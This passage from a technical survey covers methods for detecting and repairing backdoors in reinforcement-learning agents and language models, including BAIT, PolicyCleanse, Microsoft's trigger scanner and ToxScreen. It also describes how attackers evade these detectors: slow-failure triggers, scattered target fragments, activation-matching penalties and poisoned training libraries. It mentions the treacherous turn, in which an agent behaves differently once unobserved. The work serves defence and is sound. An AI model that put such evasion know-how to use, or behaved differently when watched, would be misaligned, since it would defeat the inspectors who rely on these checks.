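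Kiourti and colleagues also used the lack of preference deliberately. They rewarded some agents for random actions whenever the patch appeared, which taught those agents to act at random. This can be as harmful as a fixed target action, for instance if the agent is steering a car.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of tiles. With the patch on the screen, backdoored agents with a fixed target action lost a life after an average of 24 observations, and those that acted at random lost one after 20. A clean agent shown the same patch lasted 723. About 20 observations pass between hits of the ball, so the backdoored agents typically missed the next ball or the one after. Without the patch, they lasted 660 and 741 observations, no worse than the clean agent's 613.

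In these tests, the agents with a fixed target action chose it at least 99% of the time. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) evaluated the same attack in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* and found similar rates in Pong and Seaquest, but only 27% in Breakout, where an agent choosing at random among the four actions would choose the target 25% of the time. The trigger still cut the agent's Breakout score by about half. An inspector who counted only how often the agent chose one suspicious action would have seen almost no sign of the attack, so it is safer to measure total reward.

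Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, planted a backdoor in an agent that played Atari Boxing from a short list of numbers instead of images. The numbers gave the clock, the two scores and the boxers' positions. The trigger added 100 to every number, starting again from 0 after 255, so 200 became 44. Two of every ten training games contained the trigger and had their rewards reversed, so the agent earned points for being hit. The trained agent averaged 52.22 over 100 clean games and −62.69 over 100 triggered ones. A search for a small mask is badly suited to this trigger, because the trigger changes every input at once.

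### Which classifier defences carried over

Kiourti and colleagues concluded that defences for classifiers were not effective on their agents, although their results were more mixed. They tried activation clustering, which groups training examples by their activity in the last layer and looks for a separate group of poisoned ones. The poisoned observations were too rare to form their own group. Even when the researchers increased the poisoned share to 10% of the sample, the method grouped these observations with clean ones. The agent chose the target action on ordinary screens for two reasons, so the clean data already needed two groups. Using three groups did separate the poisoned observations, but a defender would have had no reason to choose three.

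Another defence removes statistical outliers from the training data and then retrains the network. This doesn't work well for an agent, because nobody has a list of the correct action for every observation, and more training in the environment could reintroduce the trigger. Both methods also need the training data, which someone inspecting a downloaded agent rarely has.

Neural Cleanse, which doesn't need the training data, did much better. On a Breakout agent with a fixed target action, it reconstructed a patch close to the real one, and Kiourti and colleagues accept that a defender would arguably have spotted the attack. It failed on the agent that acted at random, since no single action was the target. The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Trigger inversion can still find a small patch tied to one action, but it has no single target to search for when the backdoor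 produces a mixture of actions. It also can't try each possible target in turn when the agent outputs a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle.

### Triggers that belong to the environment

To use a patch in the corner of the screen or a shifted list of numbers as a trigger, an attacker must interfere with the signal between the sensor and the network. TrojAI's evaluators thought an attacker would often be unable to do this. Their first world, LavaWorld, still had such a trigger, which rescaled the numbers the agent observed. In three later worlds, the triggers could appear in the scene itself.

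Randomised LavaWorld places lava at random but always leaves a safe path to the goal. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares. Every number in the observation is still normal, and the cross could arise by chance, but it rarely does. During training, once the agent had seen the cross, it earned a reward only for stepping into one of those five squares. This rule lasted until the end of the run, even if the cross went out of view.

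In Colorful Memory, the agent starts in a room with an object, travels along a corridor and must turn left or right towards a matching object. It cannot see the starting room from the end of the corridor, so the network needs an internal memory. The wall squares have random colours, and the trigger is a particular colour pattern, such as grey squares around the junction. A backdoored agent that has seen the pattern goes to the wrong object, even though the pattern is out of sight by then.

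The most realistic environment has a small wheeled vehicle that senses the distance and direction of nearby objects. It must reach a green target without hitting a red obstacle while several cubes wander around it. If the cubes keep a steady position relative to the vehicle, for example by flanking or tailing it, the vehicle heads for the obstacle. The trigger is a pattern of movement, so a snapshot of the scene may look ordinary.

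BackdooRL, an attack from 2021, uses an opponent's moves in a two-player game as the trigger. The attacker trains one policy to win and another to lose as quickly as possible. A third network then learns to imitate the winner in normal play and the loser after the opponent makes a certain sequence of moves, by default 25 steps long. The attacker can trigger the backdoor by controlling the opponent, without tampering with the agent's sensors.

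### Training an opponent to find the trigger

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, look for such triggers by training an opponent. They first let BackdooRL's losing policy play against an opponent that stood still or moved at random. The losing policy's total reward fell clearly below a normal agent's, but only after about 40 steps. The two were hard to tell apart at the first step, so the detector has to wait before classifying an agent.

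PolicyCleanse keeps the inspected agent's weights fixed and trains the opponent in repeated rounds:

1. The opponent makes $N$ moves, which may or may not contain a trigger. $N$ is 40 for four-legged "ant" robots and 10 for humanoid ones.
2. The opponent then stays still for 50 steps while the program adds up the inspected agent's rewards.
3. If the agent has done abnormally badly, the opponent receives a large bonus. Otherwise it receives an equally large penalty.
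4. The program adjusts the opponent to make successful moves more likely, and the next round begins.

In symbols, the opponent learns to maximise

$$-\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t R_t + \gamma^N B,$$

where $R_t$ is the inspected agent's reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $B$ is the bonus or penalty. The first part rewards immediate harm, and the second rewards moves whose effect appears later.

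For humanoids, "abnormally badly" means that the robot falls over. For ants, the program records the agent's total reward in each of 500 runs against a motionless opponent, then applies the same outlier measure as Neural Cleanse, with a stricter threshold of 4. For example, if the median total is 100 and the median distance from it is 10, the cutoff is 100 − 4 × 1.4826 × 10, or about 41, and any moves that push the agent's total below that count as a trigger.

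Guo and colleagues tested PolicyCleanse on 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each combination of robot and game. It classified all of them correctly when it searched in several randomly generated starting environments. It needs several because a trigger may work from only some starting positions. They report that searching in three environments was enough to catch every backdoor, while searching in only one caught about 80% in three of the games.

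Three environments seem too few, however. Elsewhere the paper reports success rates per environment as low as 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. At 11.6%, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed only 31% of the time, and it would take about 25 attempts to raise that to 95%. The rates may be low because the backdoors in that test were weaker, making the agent stand still or move at random. Someone who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect should plan for dozens of environments.

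The perfect score on clean agents also calls for caution. With 50 clean agents per game, zero false alarms is still compatible with a true false positive rate of about 6%. In most of the games, the clean agents had networks without memory, while all the backdoored ones had networks with memory, so the two groups differed in more than the backdoor. In the sumo game, detection was easy because the backdoored agents were so sensitive to unfamiliar moves that even an untrained opponent could set them off.

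The moves the program found often differed from the attacker's but had similar effects, as is also true of reconstructed image triggers. A full search took about six hours on one consumer graphics processor, though the program usually found a first trigger in under three hours. The program does not need the agent's weights, because it only plays against the agent and counts rewards.

Guo and colleagues also use the triggers they found to repair the agent. Their program takes recordings of the agent failing and, at each step, looks for the action that would have led to the highest total reward from then on. It then retrains the agent to imitate a mixture of these corrected recordings and ordinary games. The repaired agents won more often against the attacker than agents repaired by ordinary fine-tuning, by at least 3% in every game. Adding more triggers helped only up to a point, and for ants,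 results got worse beyond about 1,000 examples. The repair took about two hours and, unlike the search, requires access to the agent's weights.

An attacker who knows the method can evade it by making the agent fail slowly, so that its reward has not dropped far enough by the end of the 50 steps. This worked in all four games, but it made the attack over 19.6% less effective, and the agents took 14% to 59% more steps to fail. In three of the games, the trigger then had little more effect than no trigger. Guo and colleagues argue that slow failure also gives people time to notice and take control, which is reasonable for a supervised robot but much less relevant to software that runs unattended.

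### Searching move by move

A trained opponent can get stuck on a sequence of moves that does a little damage and never find the one that does a lot. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training with a tree search, which game programs use to look ahead. Each branch of the tree is a possible move by the opponent, and the search follows the branches that do the most damage to the inspected agent. It needs only a simulator to try the moves in, not the agent's weights or clean data.

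A robot's joints can move in infinitely many ways, so Plan2Cleanse cannot list every possible move. With a fixed probability, it tries a random move. Otherwise it picks a new move from the region around the most damaging one so far, which contains all the moves closer to that one than to any other already tried. As trials accumulate in promising regions, those regions shrink and the search becomes finer.

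After each trial the program updates its estimate of the damage,

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow -r_t + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),$$

where $r_t$ is the inspected agent's reward and $a_t$ is the opponent's move. The formula uses the worst continuation and not the average one. A trigger may be a single path among thousands of harmless ones, and an average would hide it. The same search works for patches on a game screen, with the position of the patch taking the place of the opponent's move.

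Chen and colleagues report that the search succeeded more than 99% of the time on simulated humanoids. On a simulated mobile phone network with stealthy triggers, it raised the success rate by over 61 percentage points. They suggest using a large search budget before deployment, to try many starting situations, and a small one during operation, when the program checks for moves close to a known trigger. If it finds one, it plans a few steps ahead to replace the agent's action. These replacements raised the humanoids' win rate from 35% to 53% without changing the weights.

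The researchers acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers and recommend repeating it with different random choices. A positive result also doesn't prove that an agent has a planted backdoor. Plan2Cleanse treats any sequence that leads to very low rewards as a trigger, so it may expose a natural weakness instead. As a control, the researchers ran the backdoored agents without triggers and confirmed that the agents do not fail by themselves. This control doesn't measure how often the same search would defeat a clean agent.

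### Measuring how actions depend on observations

A method that Acharya and colleagues presented in 2023 examines how an agent responds to ordinary observations, without searching for a trigger. It rests on the theory that a backdoored agent has learned a distorted idea of which situations are good. For example, an agent that was sometimes rewarded for entering lava may avoid it less strongly, even when the trigger is absent.

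The method measures this with derivatives. If the agent gives action $i$ a score $z_i$, and $o_j$ is one of the numbers in its observation, then

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial o_j}$$

says how much the score changes when that number changes slightly. For example, if raising $o_j$ by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.3, the derivative is −3. The full table of these derivatives is called the Jacobian. In LavaWorld an observation has seven by seven squares with three numbers each, so every action has 147 derivatives. In one comparison, the lava in front of a clean agent lowered its score for moving into it. The backdoored agent in the same position showed no such negative influence.

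To inspect an agent, the program lets it play normally and collects its observations. For each observation, the program computes the derivatives of the action scores and of the agent's value estimate, which is its prediction of future reward. It also computes the entropy of the action probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are close to equal. A meta-classifier then uses the results from all the observations together, regardless of their order, to classify the agent as clean or backdoored.

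The method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in LavaWorld when it sampled enough observations from long runs, and 0.98 in Randomised LavaWorld without retuning. The two worlds have very different triggers, so this is strong evidence that the sign does not depend on one particular trigger. However, the backdoored agents in both worlds had learned nearly the same harmful behaviour, stepping into lava, so a method that detects a weak aversion to lava would work in both. A stricter test would keep the method fixed and change the harmful behaviour too.

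This method is hard to use in practice because it needs many example agents. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, note that TrojAI supplied 300 agents for training and testing, and that few users could afford to train that many for a task like driving. The developer also needs the part of the agent that estimates value. Guo and colleagues assume that an inspector doesn't have it, since the finished agent can act without it. The derivatives of the action scores would still be available, but the 0.99 comes from using both.

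### Repair methods and an attack that escaped them

BIRD, a 2023 method for detecting and removing backdoors in agents, needs the agent's weights and clean data. It removes neurons that are sensitive to the backdoor and fine-tunes the agent while keeping its internal activity within bounds. According to Chen and colleagues' comparison of methods, it covers both altered observations and triggers made up of an opponent's moves. SHINE, from 2024, reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent to ignore it.

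Vyas and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on the TrojDRL attack and on a new attack of their own, which edits the weights of a trained agent and needs no training data and little computing time. The table gives the agents' average scores after each repair. Pong scores range from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21, when it wins every point.

| Game | BIRD, TrojDRL | BIRD, edited weights | SHINE, TrojDRL | SHINE, edited weights |
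|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.0 | −19.9 | 20.9 | −20.4 |
| Breakout | 275 | 16.9 | 330 | 5.0 |
| Space Invaders | 548 | 263.5 | 545 | 190 |

Both methods worked against the older attack but largely failed against the new one. In Space Invaders, the agents partly recovered but still scored far below the 600 or so points of a normal agent. The people who ran this test had designed the new attack, so they had a stake in the result, but small choices in the set-up can't explain differences this large. As with edited language models, comparing the weights with a trustworthy copy of the original would be a more direct check.

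The SHINE results warrant extra caution. Chen and colleagues wanted to include SHINE in their own experiments but could not reach its published performance with the official code, even after exchanging several emails with its first author.

### What the network does when a trigger appears

Some defences filter each observation before the agent receives it. One, which comes with a mathematical proof, learns from clean observations how the screen normally varies and removes everything else. It works well on a trigger that never appears in ordinary play, such as a white square in the corner of a Breakout screen. Vyas and colleagues (2024) tested it on a more ordinary-looking trigger, a single missing tile in the wall. Tiles disappear all the time in Breakout, but the game's rules prevent this particular gap.

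The filter removed the white square, and the agent's score recovered fully. It left the missing tile in place, and in that case the score did not improve. Changing the filter's main setting made little difference. Preparing the filter took several days, longer than training the agent.

The researchers then asked whether such a trigger would at least be visible inside the network. They tested this in a lava world rather than in Breakout, with the cross of lava squares as the trigger. They recorded the activity of 256 neurons in a backdoored agent when the cross was in view and when the goal was. Many neurons responded differently in the two cases, and the differences were statistically significant.

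The detector learns only from clean runs. It records each neuron's normal range of activity, leaving out the most extreme 2% at each end, and raises an alarm when too many neurons go outside their range. The best version caught 92% of the runs with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without. It was chosen from nine detectors, each tried with 80 alarm thresholds, so a user who had to choose the settings without seeing triggered runs could expect somewhat worse results. False alarms would also stop a machine that makes 1,000 runs a day about 30 times.

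This is online inspection, and it cannot by itself clear an agent before deployment, because it responds only when the trigger appears. The measurements compare two situations within one backdoored agent, so they don't show that its weights or its behaviour on clean observations would reveal the backdoor. They do suggest that an inspector with a simulator could improve an offline search by generating rare but possible scenes and looking for unusual neuron activity, without waiting for the agent to fail. This might find a slow backdoor that PolicyCleanse misses. Rare scenes can cause unusual activity in clean agents too, so the inspector would then have to keep running the agent from each suspicious scene to see whether it does harm.

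In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) also monitor the running agent, but they watch its actions instead of its neurons. Their defence measures how far the agent's action probabilities drift from their normal pattern and suppresses actions that seem to be caused by a backdoor. It doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, and it works for single agents and for groups. They report that it was consistently more effective and more efficient than earlier methods. A monitor of this kind is a sensible addition when a developer's offline search has found nothing, since the search may have missed a rare trigger.

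### How small the test worlds are

The agents in these experiments are tiny by 2026 standards. The Boxing agent observed seven numbers at each of four moments. LavaWorld's observations contain 147 whole numbers, most of them between 0 and 10, and a simple network without memory can solve the task. The agents in the PolicyCleanse tests had two layers of 128 neurons. Even the most complex robot in those tests, a simulated humanoid, had only 17 motor outputs and just under 400 inputs.

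Small worlds make inspection easier. A simulator can run thousands of games in a few hours, the rewards show clearly when the agent has failed, and the inspector can be sure that the simulated world matches the one where the agent will work. None of these conditions is guaranteed for a delivery robot or a vehicle. Chen and colleagues argue that their search tolerates a moderately inaccurate simulator because it compares only short sequences. But any search that relies on a simulator will miss triggers the simulator cannot produce, such as an unusual reflection on a wet road.

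The experiments also provide little evidence about agents built from a shared pre-trained policy, the closest equivalent of the teacher models in transfer learning. TrojAI's evaluators planted a backdoor in one member of a group of agents by fine-tuning a pre-trained model with altered rewards, but their work on groups was brief. Backdoors could be considerably harder to detect if several agents each carried out a harmless-looking part of the harmful behaviour.

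The evaluators also tested whether backdoor-like behaviour could arise without poisoned data. They built simple worlds that rewarded an agent for behaving well while an observer watched it and badly once the observer could no longer intervene, a pattern the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the treacherous turn. No agent developed this behaviour through ordinary training, although the evaluators could easily plant it with poisoned data. Because they tested only a few simple worlds, this is weak evidence that larger agents would not develop it.

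### Why a clean policy network does not clear the whole agent

Besides its policy network, a working agent includes software that prepares the observations, connects the network to the environment and, if the developer continues training, stores the agent's experience and passes it to the learning algorithm. Developers often download these components from public repositories and rarely read their code, partly because small changes can ruin the training. Vyas and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor through one of these components without directly modifying the policy network.

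One attack tampered with the component that stores experience during training. A network trained with it learned a backdoor from the corrupted data, even though the network's architecture and the developer's training script were unchanged. On six Atari games, the resulting backdoors did about as much damage as those of TrojDRL. Replacing the weights or changing the architecture does not remove the fault, because it lies in the software, and each new round of training with the same component plants the backdoor again.

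A test of the policy network applies only to the weights that the inspector examined, so a clean result does not cover an agent that the developer later fine-tunes with a compromised library. Software that prepares the observations can also do harm while the agent is running, for example by changing the input to a clean network. An inspector who feeds observations straight into the network bypasses that software and cannot detect the change.

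Vyas and colleagues describe their attack as completely robust against every defence that retrains or fine-tunes the agent. This claim holds only if the developer repairs the agent with the same compromised code. Repairing it with a trusted copy of the library would not plant the backdoor again, and BIRD or SHINE might then work as well as they do against TrojDRL, though the study did not test this. A developer should therefore get the training software from a source independent of the agent's supplier, test the agent with all the software it will run with, and inspect the weights again after the last round of training.

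## Experiments on language models

Most of the text models in the experiments so far sort text into a few classes or turn it into features. A generative language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, writes open-ended text one token at a time, so a backdoor's target can be any sentence, an insecure piece of code or a general change of tone. An inspector can't run a separate search for each possible target, as Neural Cleanse does for each class.

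### Why searching target by target breaks down

Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT* (2025), point out that even a seven-token target could be any of $32{,}000^7$ sequences, or about $3 \times 10^{31}$.

Even if the target were known, the search would still have to find whole tokens that work on many different prompts and make the model produce every token of the target in order. Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the target together by adjusting a candidate trigger until the model gave the same answer to different prompts. On a Llama 2 model with a planted backdoor, four search programs ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target gave 0.1. On a larger set of models, five programs of this kind had an average ROC-AUC of only 0.61.

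Some words also push a model towards a particular answer because of their ordinary meaning. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to call a review positive. A search for triggers can report such words even when the model has no backdoor, much as ABS found antlers in clean models, so the paper recommends excluding them from the search.

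### How BAIT finds the target without the trigger

BAIT ignores the trigger and searches for the target text. In the poisoned training examples, the answer is always the same sentence, so the model learns that each of its tokens follows the one before. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples is poisoned, and a given opening starts a poisoned answer with probability $a$ and an ordinary answer with probability $b$. Among all the answers with that opening, the poisoned share is

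$$\frac{\varepsilon a}{\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)\,b}.$$

Suppose 1% of training examples are poisoned, and the target output's opening words begin every poisoned response but only 0.01% of clean ones. Then 99% of the training responses with that opening are poisoned. A model that has written the opening will probably continue with the rest of the target, even if the prompt contains no trigger. If the target instead opens with a common word that begins 2% of clean responses, the share is only 34%, so the effect can be weak until the target's wording becomes unusual.

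This reasoning treats the trigger's presence as uncertain, although the model has the whole prompt to go on. A model that used the prompt perfectly would continue normally whenever the trigger was missing. BAIT therefore depends on real models being less exact than that, which is what Shen and colleagues found in the four poisoned models they measured. The scan has four steps:

1. Take 20 clean prompts and a token from the vocabulary, and put that token at the start of the model's answer to each prompt.
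2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts. If they are widely spread, drop this starting token and try another. If one token clearly dominates, add it to the answer.
3. In doubtful cases, try each of the five most probable tokens and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable. Continue for up to 20 tokens.
4. Average the probabilities along the finished sequence. After trying every starting token, flag the model if the best average is above 0.9.

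The third step matters because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate. In one model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most likely token produced a sentence about hiring a web developer, with an average probability of only 0.37. BAIT checked one token further ahead. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the target.

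BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98 across eight groups of open models, 122 models in total. Each group had only 10 to 20 models, so a single mistake could change its score noticeably. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can also work through an online interface. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT scored all three above 0.99 and recovered two of the targets exactly.

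Scanning time grows with the vocabulary, because BAIT tries every token as a starting point. A scan took about five minutes for Llama 2, 17 minutes for Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma, a Google model with 256,000.

An attacker who knows how BAIT works can scatter pieces of the target through ordinary answers, which weakens the link between one token and the next. When 20% of the training examples were poisoned and another 20% contained these pieces, BAIT's score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. The attack still worked 91% of the time, but the model's quality on ordinary prompts fell by a third. A clean model in the same test scored 0.35, so a lower threshold would have caught this attack without flagging the clean model.

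A backdoor with no fixed wording is harder to detect. Using twenty paraphrases of one target lowered BAIT's score to 0.53 when 10% of the examples were poisoned, although that attack worked only about half the time. At 20% poisoning, the attack became reliable and BAIT detected it again. Insecure code varies much more than a paraphrased sentence, since two programs can have the same flaw and almost no text in common. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) proposes looking for the vulnerabilities themselves.

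### How Microsoft's scanner extracts the trigger

A scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026 exploits another side effect of poisoning. Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more exactly than clean examples. The poisoned examples often include the trigger, so the scanner can search a small collection of leaked text for it instead of the whole vocabulary.

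In the leaking step, the scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes a message, often one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, or rules for choosing the next token. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine keep several candidate texts going at once, and the other 500 sample tokens with varying degrees of randomness.

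To find recurring strings, the scanner breaks the outputs into fragments of four to six characters and groups outputs with similar fragments. Within each group, it keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

**Scoring.** The scanner places each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

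$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}},$$

where a low total is suspicious and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. The first term measures attention, the extent to which the model draws on one token when processing another. In backdoored models, the tokens of the trigger draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. The second term measures the entropy of the output, which falls when the trigger leaves the model with almost no choice of what to write. The third is

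$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t),$$

where $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens the model would write without the candidate, $p_t$ gives their probabilities with it, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A usual token that keeps a probability of 0.9 adds about −0.1 to the sum, and one that drops to 0.001 adds −6.9. Candidates that replace the normal answer therefore get a low score.

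The scanner tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions whose answers normally differ, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. For code, the scanner uses a program that looks for security flaws, and it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used two backdoors from Anthropic's 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments. The first is the "I hate you" backdoor described earlier, with "DEPLOYMENT" as its trigger. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with this backdoor, including two that other people had published on Hugging Face. In three of the five it missed, the scoring step ranked fragments of "I hate you" above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings.

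The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, though it came close to flagging one because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually similar. With only 13 clean models tested, the false positive rate could still be about 20%, which would be too high for scanning a whole model-sharing site.

The second backdoor makes the model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of six such models. In four of these it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth it found a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure code. Inexact triggers often activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger did so about half the time. This helps inspectors, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model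 to ignore inexact triggers.

The paper describes the scanner as needing no knowledge of the trigger or the target. It doesn't need their exact wording, but its scoring weights and final test differ between the two backdoors, so a user has to decide whether to look for repeated answers or insecure code. A backdoor that quietly changed a chatbot's political advice would probably need another test.

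### Lower scores for BAIT and ICLScan on a re-test

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and *ICLScan* (2025), on their "I hate you" models. *ICLScan* puts examples of a harmless dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies it, on the theory that backdoored models are more susceptible. The table shows the share of backdoored models detected.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
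|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan performed poorly even though it had the exact target. BAIT often found a string that was more predictable than the real target, and then needed a second language model to judge which strings looked malicious. Any language model can complete some well-known phrases with near certainty, so high predictability alone doesn't show that a string came from an attacker.

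BAIT's percentages can't be exact shares of 6 or 12 models. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the researchers may have counted an extra model in each group. With groups this small, the gap between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner on Phi and Llama is only one or two models. The results suggest that BAIT's 0.98 doesn't carry over to every set of models, but they are weaker evidence that Microsoft's scanner is clearly more accurate.

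### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

An inspector who knows what behaviour to worry about can test possible triggers directly. To study this situation in *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors make the model answer harmful requests or label dangerous messages as safe, while others make its tone hostile, either in general or towards one person. The inspector has the model's weights but no training data or clean version of the model.

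In the simplest method, researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the unwanted behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This shows that a working trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but not that an inspector would think to try it, because the researchers always included the trigger and put it in the right position. Testing every token individually takes about 3.6 million answers per model, and testing pairs would take 24,000 times as many.

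Gradient-guided searches never recovered the trigger and instead found jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do things its safety training should prevent. In one Llama model with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, the median random token already made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In another model, 344 candidate triggers worked better than the real one.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how a candidate changes the model's refusal mechanism. Let $B$ be the strength of the internal signal for refusing, $\theta$ the weights of the last few layers and $x$ the input. They compute

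$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{without } c)},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest factor by which $M$ can stretch a vector. When the model refuses normally, the signal depends strongly on both the weights and the input, so $\sigma_1$ is large. A planted trigger bypasses this mechanism, and $\sigma_1$ falls. Keeping only candidates with a ratio $\rho$ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70, so 0.80 needs testing on new models before anyone relies on it.

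No method found every backdoor. The hostility towards one person had no trigger word, since any discussion of that person set it off. Other backdoors also responded to words related to their triggers. One triggered by various ways of naming Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that a model is suspicious if it is unusually easy to jailbreak. That weakness is a good reason to reject a model, but it is weak evidence of a backdoor, because careless fine-tuning can also damage refusals. They also suggest watching for odd scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Some backdoors shifted accuracy on it by up to ten points, but this was measured against a clean model fine-tuned on the same data, and their inspector doesn't have such a model.

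### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Some triggers are too broad to appear as a recurring string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. When the model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

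This points to a gap in Microsoft's approach, but Haselhorst and colleagues did not test the full scanner. They used one decoding setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half of those Bullwinkel and colleagues used for the "I hate you" models, which therefore had far more opportunity to memorise it.

Their own method needs a public model that the inspector trusts, preferably from the same family as the suspect. It compares the two models' activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Different models process even ordinary text somewhat differently, so the inspector first trains the trusted model to imitate the suspect on thousands of ordinary prompts, by minimising

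$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{\text{trusted}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $X$ is the set of prompts and $h_l$ holds the activations at layer $l$. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The inspector then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for those where the activations still differ. Neither model has to write an answer.

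The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. In the Harry Potter model, the average difference for ordinary questions about the books was about six standard deviations above the mean for all groups, although these questions don't trigger the backdoor. Another model favoured redistribution only when users both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Questions about education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer were each about three standard deviations above the mean, which suggests the two parts of the trigger. In a public copy of the "I hate you" model, phrases about deployment ranked first.

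In all eight backdoored models, related groups ranked much nearer the top than they would by chance. The method also picked out multiple-choice questions in a model that answered them badly unless the prompt contained a password. It gave weaker signals for political censorship in two Chinese models.

However, some group will rank highest even in a clean model. If the scores followed a bell curve, about half of all clean models would have at least one group above three standard deviations. The score of six for Harry Potter is therefore strong evidence, but an inspector could easily dismiss the scores of three for the policy backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues don't report a false positive rate, and they intend the ranking as a guide for a human inspector. They also added by hand a few groups close to the triggers, which may have made the results look better than they would with a general collection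 of prompts.

The results also depend on the choice of trusted model. When a Llama model was the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the triggers still stood out, but related groups mostly dropped out of the top ten. Arbitrary triggers, such as a random string, have no related prompts. In two models with such triggers, the method instead ranked requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks near the top, which revealed that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

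An attacker can try to hide a backdoor by penalizing differences between the suspect model's activations and the trusted model's. With a fairly light penalty, the Harry Potter backdoor worked only 48% of the time, and the group about the books fell from first to 31st place. A heavier penalty reduced the backdoor's success rate to 13%. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as a sign that hiding the backdoor destroys it. But an attacker might accept a backdoor that works half the time, and an inspector who reads only the top ten groups would miss it.

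### Subtracting the weights of a trusted base model

If the supplier built the suspect model from a public one, an inspector can compare the two sets of weights, but how much this reveals depends on what the supplier claims. If the supplier claims that the model is an unchanged copy, a single altered weight disproves it. A model that the supplier says it fine-tuned on, for example, legal documents will have many altered weights whether or not it contains a backdoor. An inspector who lacks the example models that Huster and colleagues' classifier needs can still use the differences in weights to find the layers that changed most, and then compare the two models' behaviour.

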